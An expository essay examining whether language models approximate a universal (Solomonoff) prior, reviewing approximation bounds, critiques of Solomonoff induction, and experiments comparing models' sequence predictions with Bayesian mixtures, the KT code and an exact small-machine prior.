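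But giving every sequence positive probability is a much weaker property than dominance, as in the case of the identity machine. Suppose limits on the scores keep a network's highest probability at or below 0.999999. On an endless run of one token, the network's loss is at least 1.4 bits per million tokens. This is negligible in practice, but the total grows without limit, whereas a universal prior's total loss on the run is bounded. If rounding instead raises the highest probability to exactly 1, every other token gets probability zero, which an exact softmax would not allow.

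### What an approximation keeps

Li and Teng calculate how much of a mixture's guarantee still holds for a network that only approximates the mixture. Suppose the network's average log loss on its training distribution exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most η bits. Then its total squared error, averaged over sources by weight, exceeds the mixture's by at most η·ln 2. But for a single source of weight w, the excess can be as large as a constant times η/w, so a network with a small average gap can still predict a rare source very poorly.

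The proof works by making a good predictor worse after a rare opening. If a sequence's opening has a probability of one in a million under the mixture, the predictor can be changed to give each digit a probability of 1/2 for the 1,000 digits after that opening. This adds at most 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001 bits to the average loss, but it makes all 1,000 predictions useless on that sequence.

Approximation also makes the choice of machine more important. Suppose program lengths for any source differ by at most c bits between two machines. If we train a network on one machine's universal mixture and test it on the other's, Li and Teng's bound on the excess error includes a term proportional to η·4^c. With η = 0.001 and c = 10, η·4^c is about 1,000. With c = 840, the length in bits of the Brainfuck interpreter, it has more than 500 digits. The actual error may be far smaller than this worst-case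 bound, but the bound is too large to be a useful guarantee.

For a universal mixture on sequences of unlimited length, η can't be finite. The mixture gives the network's own sequence z some positive weight w. If η were finite, Li and Teng's bound would limit the network's total loss on z to about 1.6·(log2(1/w) + η/w) bits, but the network loses at least one bit on every digit, so its total loss has no limit. Over any realistic length, though, failure on z by itself would add almost nothing to η, because the weight of z could be as low as about 2^(−128 billion) for the 8-billion-parameter model.

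### Two defences that conflict

Philosophical critics of Solomonoff induction have argued that two common defences of it are incompatible. Their argument has five steps:

1. Universal priors depend on the reference machine. Defenders reply that the priors converge as data accumulate, so the choice doesn't matter in the long run.
2. No program can compute a universal prior. Defenders reply that we can compute approximations to it.
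3. A usable approximation has to return probabilities in a finite time, so it is a computable predictor.
4. Every computable predictor gives some infinite computable sequence a probability of zero, and two predictors need not do this for the same sequences.
5. If one predictor gives a sequence positive probability and the other gives it zero, they may never come to agree, even if they see the same data.

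Anyone who defends the universal prior by pointing to approximations therefore can't also assume that the effect of the machine will disappear.

The predictions of different universal priors converge with probability 1 when a computable source generates the data, but Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

The third step holds even though a program can produce rising estimates of M_U(x) without ever settling on a value, because someone has to decide when to stop and make a prediction. Sterkenburg argues that a computable stopping rule makes the whole procedure a computable predictor, which can't be universal. If the rule isn't computable, no program can carry out the procedure.

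Laplace's rule and a simple mixture can illustrate the last step. The mixture gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. After ten digits of that sequence, the mixture gives the correct next digit a probability above 0.999, while Laplace's rule gives it 1/2. As the sequence continues, the mixture's probability approaches 1 and that of Laplace's rule stays at or near 1/2, so they disagree permanently. Before any data, the mixture gave this outcome a probability of about 1/2.

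Language models are computable, so they can only be defended as approximations to a universal prior. No theorem guarantees that two models trained on different corpora will eventually agree on every computable source. This weakens the argument in *Algorithmic Compression* that we needn't worry about the choice of machine. A biased distribution over programs does no lasting harm to an exact universal prior, but it may do lasting harm to a network trained on samples from that distribution.

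A trained network's predictions come entirely from its parameters and the computation it performs with them. This makes it hard to argue that the network's real prior is the universal one and that the approximation is only a tool for calculation. That argument may make sense for a person who endorses Solomonoff induction as an ideal.

A better reply is that predictors can still converge within a restricted class of sources. If two mixtures give positive weight to the source that generates the data, both converge to it with probability 1, and so to each other. *Algorithmic Compression* reports that LSTMs and Transformers trained on sources whose next digit depends on a varying number of earlier digits made almost the same predictions as the exact Bayesian algorithm, even on individual sequences.

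We can also define a class by how much computation its programs may use. For example, the class could contain the roughly two million programs of up to 20 bits, each allowed a million steps to print its next symbol. An equal-weight mixture of these programs is computable, and its total loss is at most 21 bits more than that of any program in the class. The mixture's loss on its own sequence z grows without limit, so z must lie outside the class. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that AI systems should similarly aim to predict nearly as well as any accessible predictor that needs far less computation than the system has available.

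This reply requires someone to choose the class of sources. Choosing "sources that programs of up to 20 bits can produce quickly" makes an assumption about the world, and so does choosing "sources like those behind human text". Such an assumption may be reasonable, but it goes beyond computability, which was supposed to be the only assumption universal induction needed.

### Models that write and run programs

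Current language models can often write a program, run it and use the result, which removes some of the limits of a bare network. On the sequence with ever-longer runs of zeros, such a model could write a program that counts the zeros and predicts each 1 exactly. It could also store information in files instead of its context window. Ebtekar and colleagues cite work by Li and Wang showing that Transformers with a fixed number of bits are Turing complete, which means they can carry out any computation given unlimited room for intermediate results.

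The ability to run every program doesn't make a system a universal predictor. The network, the interpreter and the rule for when to answer together form a larger program, and Putnam's construction applies to that program if it always answers. Without a time limit, it may never answer, because some of the programs it runs may never stop.

Making random choices doesn't make a predictor universal either. Wan and Mei point out that language models usually sample with pseudo-random number generators, which are deterministic. Legg shows that even if the predictor uses a truly random source, a program can simulate the predictor, estimate its probabilities and choose the less likely digit, which keeps the predictor's performance close to chance.

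A system connected to the internet can receive information that its own program doesn't contain, so we can't construct z from the program alone. But the outside world may also be computable, as Ebtekar and colleagues allow when they discuss the engineers who build such systems. In that case, the system and its surroundings together still form a computable process.

Being able to run programs also doesn't make it practical to search through all of them. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit strings, and starting each one as a program would take 13 days at a million per second. For 60-bit strings, it would take more than 36,000 years. A language model can propose a useful program thousands of bits long without such a search, but the programs it proposes depend on its training.

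### Ability without universality

A system can fail on z and still do well at the tasks people give it. To construct z for a large model, we would have to run the model at every step and choose the token to which it assigns the lowest probability, and ordinary data don't arise this way. If human reasoning is computable, the same argument applies to scientists.

Systems first trained on text have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that in November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that the fastest possible method for multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. Decades of earlier work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37,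 and many researchers expected the answer to be 2. A system can prove a theorem by finding one valid argument after many failed attempts, without being able to predict every computable sequence.

Such a result isn't evidence of exact universality either. Dominance concerns strings of every length, so no finite number of successes could establish it. A finite number of failures couldn't rule it out without a proof like Putnam's, because a universal prior can make arbitrarily bad predictions on short data. Tests on deployed models can still measure how well the models predict particular kinds of sequence, and how much evidence it takes to overturn a prediction that their training favours.

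## What measurements show about language models' priors

If a language model predicts like the universal prior of some unusual machine, its total log loss can exceed that of a given computable predictor by at most a fixed number of bits. Without this property, called dominance, the excess can keep growing. We can therefore compare a model with a simple predictor on longer and longer sequences and see whether the excess levels off.

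Short sequences can make a predictor whose extra loss is bounded look worse than one whose extra loss keeps growing. A mixture that gives the rival a weight of 1/1024 may fall 10 bits behind it within a few dozen symbols and then lose nothing more. A predictor that loses 0.1 bits more than the rival on every symbol is only 2.4 bits behind after 24 symbols, but 100,000 bits behind after a million.

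### Coin flips and starting biases

Coin flips are the easiest case because we know exactly how a Bayesian predictor should respond to them. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models 50 differently worded prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, base models mostly ignored the figure and still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Models trained to follow instructions matched the stated figure somewhat better, especially when it was 0% or 100%.

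Actual flips influenced the predictions more than the statement did. Three flips in the prompt improved the predictions considerably, but even 100 did not make them fully match the coin.

To study updating, the researchers used a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% for the next 50. The standard Bayesian rule for a coin with a fixed bias counts every flip equally. A rule that multiplies the old counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip fit the models' predictions better. The best value of γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across models. Under this rule the total count settles at 1/(1 − γ), so the models' effective memory was about 1.4 to 11 flips.

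If a model kept discounting in this way on an unchanging coin, its extra loss would grow without limit. When γ is 1/2 and the coin is fair, the predicted probability of heads never settles, and in the long run it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average loss is then 1.44 bits per flip instead of 1. But the coin in this experiment did change, and a mixture that included changing coins would also give less weight to older flips. We can't tell from the fitted values whether the models had inferred a change or would discount old flips on any coin.

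*BayesBench* (2026) used coins with a fixed bias and showed models 100 flips one at a time. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 1/2, while larger ones often became too confident. A model that predicts heads with probability 95% when the true probability is 75% loses on average about 0.32 bits more per flip than if it predicted 75%. The total extra loss can stay within a limit only if this error shrinks as the model sees more flips.

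### The order of the flips

If a coin's bias is fixed, the order of its flips carries no information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used this fact to test language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.6 after 50 flips, then generates more flips and adds each one to the prompt. Its prediction may change in any single run, but a Bayesian predictor that treats order as irrelevant must still give heads a probability of 0.6 on average over many runs, because the generated flips contain no new evidence about the coin. This requirement is called the martingale property.

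Falck and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4. Most models passed with 25 generated coin flips, but more of them drifted with 100. Most also failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented patient records. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian on such data. They also pointed out that small errors accumulate when a model reads its own output. For example, if the chance of an error is 1% at each step, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 63%.

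A universal prior would also fail the martingale test. After 0 and 1 have alternated for twenty digits, M_U predicts a 0 next and a 1 after that. The prediction depends on the position because M_U's mixture includes sources in which order matters, as well as coins. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) treats mixtures over sources in which order doesn't matter as a special case of mixtures over sources in which a symbol can depend on earlier ones. The test can therefore show that a model doesn't treat flips as interchangeable, but a model that fails it can still be a Bayesian mixture.

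Later work treats departures from Bayesian updating as a matter of degree. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian updating on interchangeable data, but measure how much those effects increase log loss. In their tests, the models' predictions were closer to a Bayesian predictor's than to the raw frequencies of the examples. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) drops the assumption that order is irrelevant and keeps only the martingale property, which requires that a model's belief not shift systematically as the model generates more answers.

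### Falling behind a simple code

Hector Zenil and colleagues measured excess loss directly in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Their rival was the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared so far. With three possible symbols, one that has appeared k times in n gets a probability of

(k + 1/2)/(n + 3/2).

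The KT code ignores order, so it never learns that two symbols alternate.

The researchers also built a mixture of 177,591 programs, which is small enough to compute exactly. Each program prints a sequence of 0s, 1s and 2s. Some repeat a single symbol or a block of up to five symbols, and the others use a rule to choose each symbol based on the previous one or two. Programs with shorter descriptions get more weight. Describing a program that prints one symbol forever takes 3.58 bits, while describing one that uses a rule based on the previous two symbols takes 20.43 bits.

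They then added the KT code to this mixture with a weight of 0.10. The mixture can therefore trail the code by at most log2(1/0.10) = 3.32 bits, and the largest gap they measured was 3.316 bits. A network trained only on the programs' output trailed the code by 112.4 bits and was still falling behind by 5.1 bits per symbol. Its training data included no random streams, so training did not push it to reserve any probability for them.

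Zenil and colleagues ran the same comparison on 26 checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They supplied the digits without spaces, took each model's probabilities for 0, 1 and 2, and rescaled them to add up to 1. After 24 symbols, all 26 exceeded 3.32 bits on their worst stream. The best checkpoint was 4.5 bits worse than the KT code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

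These gaps are too large to come from a failure to learn alone. A predictor that always gives each digit a probability of 1/3 loses 38.0 bits over 24 symbols. The KT code's smallest possible loss is 5.6 bits, when one symbol repeats throughout, so uniform guessing loses at most 32.4 bits more than the KT code. The median checkpoint exceeded that gap on its worst stream, so it must have made confident predictions that were wrong.

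The 3.32-bit limit applies only to mixtures that give the KT code a weight of at least 0.10, so a predictor that exceeds it may still have dominance. A mixture can trail the code by up to 7 bits if it gives the code a weight of 1/128, and by up to 13 bits if the weight is 1/8192. A universal prior could trail it by more than 13 bits, because the KT code would probably need a program of a hundred bits or more on a compact machine. Even Tromp's program for the prime numbers takes 167 bits.

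The researchers therefore followed six checkpoints to 256 symbols. In three of them, the excess on the worst stream levelled off:

| Checkpoint | Excess over the KT code, from 96 to 256 symbols |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 6.7 to 8.3 bits |
| Qwen3 base, 30 billion | 7.2 to 7.7 bits |
| Ministral base, 14 billion | 12.0 to 13.1 bits |

A mixture that gave the KT code a weight between about 2^(−7) and 2^(−13) would produce the same pattern. The total excess of the other three checkpoints kept growing, by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.5 each time the stream doubled in length. Their excess per symbol was falling, but the total showed no sign of approaching a limit by 256 symbols.

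Levelling off against one rival is much weaker than universality. The KT code never falls behind itself, yet it can't learn a simple alternation.

They also tested whether the models' predictions could come from any mixture of the 177,591 programs. They rejected this possibility in 80 of 91 tests. In the other 11, the models' probabilities varied too much between repeated readings for the test to be conclusive. Each program prints one fixed sequence, so a predictor fails if it gives probability to any continuation that none of the programs prints. A universal prior would also fail, so this result isn't evidence against universal induction.

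### Commas, spaces and other tokens

After a digit, a language model may assign probability to a comma, a space or the end of the text. Rescaling the probabilities of the three digits to sum to 1 discards the probability assigned to all other tokens, which was as much as 83% for one checkpoint. If a model gave the digits only 17% at every step, its loss without rescaling would be about 2.6 bits per symbol higher, or 650 bits over 256 symbols. A universal prior would soon assign nearly all its probability to digits, so its total loss from this source would stay bounded, however long the sequence.

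The three checkpoints that levelled off also gave the most probability to tokens other than digits. Zenil and colleagues treat this as a confound, because the rescaled predictor might level off even if the model would not. One can defend the rescaling on the grounds that a comma is only layout and carries no information about which digit comes next. But then the result describes only the model's preferences among digits, not its whole prior.

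Layout also affected an apparent trend with model size. Each model's score measures how strongly its loss depended on the description length of the program that generated a sequence, on a scale where the exact mixture scores 0 and the KT code scores 1. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score fell from 1.42 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.08 at 27 billion, which made larger models appear more biased toward short programs. In the gemma-4 family, it rose from 0.70 at 2 billion to 1.63 at 31 billion.

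Adding a space after each digit removed the decline in the Qwen family's scores between 0.8 and 9 billion parameters, leaving only the drop at 27 billion. It also changed one gemma model's score from 2.47 to −1.74. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that model size increases or decreases the preference for short programs.

### Similarity within and across families

The same data give a rough picture of each model's prior over programs. Within 40 symbols, the 177,591 programs show only 3,945 distinguishable behaviours. Zenil and colleagues found the weights on these behaviours that best reproduced each model's predictions, then compared the weights between models. The average correlation was 0.19 for models from the same family and 0.21 for models from different families, a difference that chance could easily explain.

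Models in one family often share much of their training data. If the corpus determined the weights on these programs, we would expect the weights to be more similar within a family than across families. However, no mixture of the programs fits the models' predictions well, so the fitted weights are poor estimates and could miss a real similarity.

The part of the predictions that no mixture could explain correlated more strongly within families (0.47) than across them (0.29). The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the first result, and the fitting method may produce some of the correlation.

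### Distance from one machine's prior

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) compared language models with the prior of a small machine. The machine has five instructions, which move left or right along a tape of bits, flip the current bit, and open or close a loop. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions, stopped each after at most 1,024 steps, and weighted the programs by length. Because the blank tape is all zeros, outputs full of zeros have short programs. To remove this bias, they added a bit to every program that determines whether to swap the 0s and 1s in its output. They could then compute this limited prior's predictions exactly.

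The researchers tested 105 configurations, each a model served in a particular way. In one task, the model saw several inputs to a hidden program with their outputs, and predicted the output for a new input. In the other, it saw a program's output digit by digit, and predicted whether a 0, a 1 or the end of the output would come next. For 81 configurations, covering 46 models, the researchers could read the model's probabilities as well as its answers.

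Models answered up to 92% of questions about new inputs correctly, but 45 of the 46 models were farther from the exact prior than a baseline that treats 0, 1 and the end as equally likely at every step. Ozelim and Zenil measured distance by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap.

A large distance from this prior doesn't imply poor prediction. The researchers chose outputs of three to eight digits in equal numbers, while the prior strongly favours shorter ones. After two digits, the prior gave an average probability of 0.82 to the output ending there, although none of the chosen outputs did. On these outputs, the exact prior had a loss of 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for the baseline. Of 80 configurations, 39 predicted better than the exact prior.

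Predictions about the end accounted for 89% of the distance in the digit-by-digit task. When the researchers compared only the probabilities of 0 and 1, 69 of the 80 configurations were still farther from the exact prior than the baseline. The average distance was 0.121 bits for the models and 0.057 for the baseline.

A different reference machine could change these distances considerably. The longest program in the experiment has a code of 38 bits, excluding a penalty for running time, whereas an interpreter that runs one compact machine's programs on another can take hundreds of bits. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge that the invariance theorem does not rule out large differences at this scale. They report that their machine ranks short strings much as an earlier family of small Turing machines does, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 for strings of up to 12 digits. Nobody has yet repeated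 the comparison with language models using another reference machine.

Instruction training increased the distance in two model families with matched versions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is the baseline, the score fell from 0.47 to 0.39 for Ministral and from 0.45 to 0.31 for Qwen3. Yet in the experiment with 177,591 programs, instruction training barely changed the same two families' preference for short descriptions. These findings are compatible because the differences in distance between models come mainly from predictions about when an answer ends. Instruction training may have changed those predictions more than it changed which patterns the models expect.

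As they saw more examples, the models also lost about one correct answer for every two they gained. The exact prior lost one for every nine gained. Even correct Bayesian updating can lose a correct answer. Suppose hypotheses with weights 0.2 and 0.5 predict A, and one with weight 0.3 predicts B. If the next example rules out only the hypothesis with weight 0.5, the probability of A falls from 0.7 to 0.4. A Bayesian predictor would then switch to B, even if the hypothesis with weight 0.2 is true and A is therefore correct.

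### What the prompt leaves out

The researchers told the models in the prompts that a fixed program had produced the data, but did not describe the machine, the weights or how the outputs were selected. Even a perfect Bayesian reasoner would have been far from the exact prior if it had different assumptions about which programs are likely. The experiment therefore measures a model's updating and its guess about the task together. Ozelim and Zenil propose giving models a full description of the machine and its prior, but have not yet run that test.

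The format of the prompt mattered more than its wording. In a trial with five models, rewording the instructions or shuffling the examples had little effect. But when the researchers marked the end of an output with an x instead of a full stop, one model's distance from this prior fell from 0.469 to 0.229 bits. Some chat templates reduced the measured distance only because they made the three probabilities unreadable. The software then recorded the probabilities as equal, which is closer to this prior than most models' real predictions are.

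Older and much smaller models have done better on an easier comparison. An informal experiment in 2025 tested several sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 10,000 binary sequences from a version of the sampler that Grau-Moya and colleagues had used. The experiment separated the digits with commas and rescaled the models' probabilities for 0 and 1. All the GPT-2 models predicted much better than Markov models fitted to separate samples. They came close to a Transformer trained on such sequences, although that network had only about a tenth of the training that Grau-Moya and colleagues used. Larger versions had a slight advantage on long sequences but were not consistently better.

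That result shows that training on text helps a network predict many outputs of random programs. It provides little evidence about dominance, because a network can do well on average even if its losses on rare sequences are unlimited.

### A limit that holds for any prior

Ozelim and Zenil also looked for a test that doesn't depend on their choice of machine. Each output in the digit-by-digit task comes from a program. A Bayesian mixture that gives that program a weight of w loses at most log2(1/w) bits on the output, whatever machine defines the weights.

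The total loss exceeded 10 bits for 86.7% of the 23,998 pairs of a configuration and an output, and 20 bits for 39.3%. When only the losses on 0s and 1s are counted, the figures are 26.1% and 8.4%.

A predictor can easily lose more than 10 bits on these outputs. The baseline loses 1.58 bits per symbol, so it passes 10 bits whenever an output has six or more digits, which is half of the time. The exact prior, which is a Bayesian mixture, loses about 17 bits per output on average. A loss above 10 bits implies only that a mixture making the same predictions would have to give the program a weight below 1/1024. The losses above 20 bits are stronger evidence of poor predictions, since the baseline never loses more than 14.3 bits on an output of this length.

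Ozelim and Zenil also checked whether the losses were shrinking, by dividing the loss on steps 5 to 8 by the loss on steps 1 to 4. A steady loss gives a ratio of 1. If the total loss has a fixed limit, the ratio must eventually approach 0 as the blocks of steps get longer. The ratio was 0.42 for the digits and 1.03 for the end of the output. The losses on digits were therefore shrinking, as a limit requires, but every output finished by the ninth step, which is too early to tell whether the total has a limit.

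### The identification problem

Longer tests would help, but no finite test can exclude every universal prior. The lemma of Leike and Hutter, which showed how to write an arbitrary belief into a universal prior, also lets us write in a whole language model. Let ρ be the model's predictor and ξ a universal mixture, and define

ξ′ = (1 − 2^(−1,000,000))·ρ + 2^(−1,000,000)·ξ.

This mixture is universal, so it is the prior of some universal machine. It predicts almost exactly as the language model does until the model's total loss exceeds that of ξ by nearly a million bits. The gap was far smaller in all the tests above, so testing ξ′ instead of the model would have given practically the same results.

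By the diagonal argument, the model and ξ′ are different predictors, but they differ noticeably only on sequences that the model predicts extremely badly. After about a million bits of excess loss, ξ′ shifts its weight to ξ and recovers, while the model's excess loss may keep growing. Ozelim and Zenil draw the same conclusion about their own data. A prior can give the true program an arbitrarily small weight, so sequences that end by the ninth step can't rule out a large but finite constant.

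The claim that a model has the prior of some universal machine is therefore testable only if it sets a limit on the constant. All 26 checkpoints refute the claim that a model never trails the KT code by more than 3.32 bits. If the limit is 14 bits, three of the six checkpoints followed to 256 symbols are consistent with it. A corpus may correspond to a constant of billions of bits. With a limit that large, a model's loss could exceed a competing predictor's by one bit on every symbol for a billion symbols without refuting the claim.

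Even without such a limit, each measurement gives a minimum for the constant. The checkpoint that needed 128 more bits than the KT code can match the predictions of a universal prior only if that prior gives the code a weight of about 2^(−128) or less, setting aside the effects of rescaling. The measurement also shows how much worse the checkpoint predicts than the code at that length, whether or not the excess would eventually stop growing.

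A more decisive experiment would fix the rival and the largest acceptable constant in advance. It would also count the probability the model gives to commas and other tokens, and repeat the test with several ways of writing the digits. The sequences would have to be long enough for a steady excess loss to exceed the constant. If the constant is 100 bits, an excess of 0.1 bits per symbol exceeds it only after 1,000 symbols, about four times as many as in the longest of these tests.
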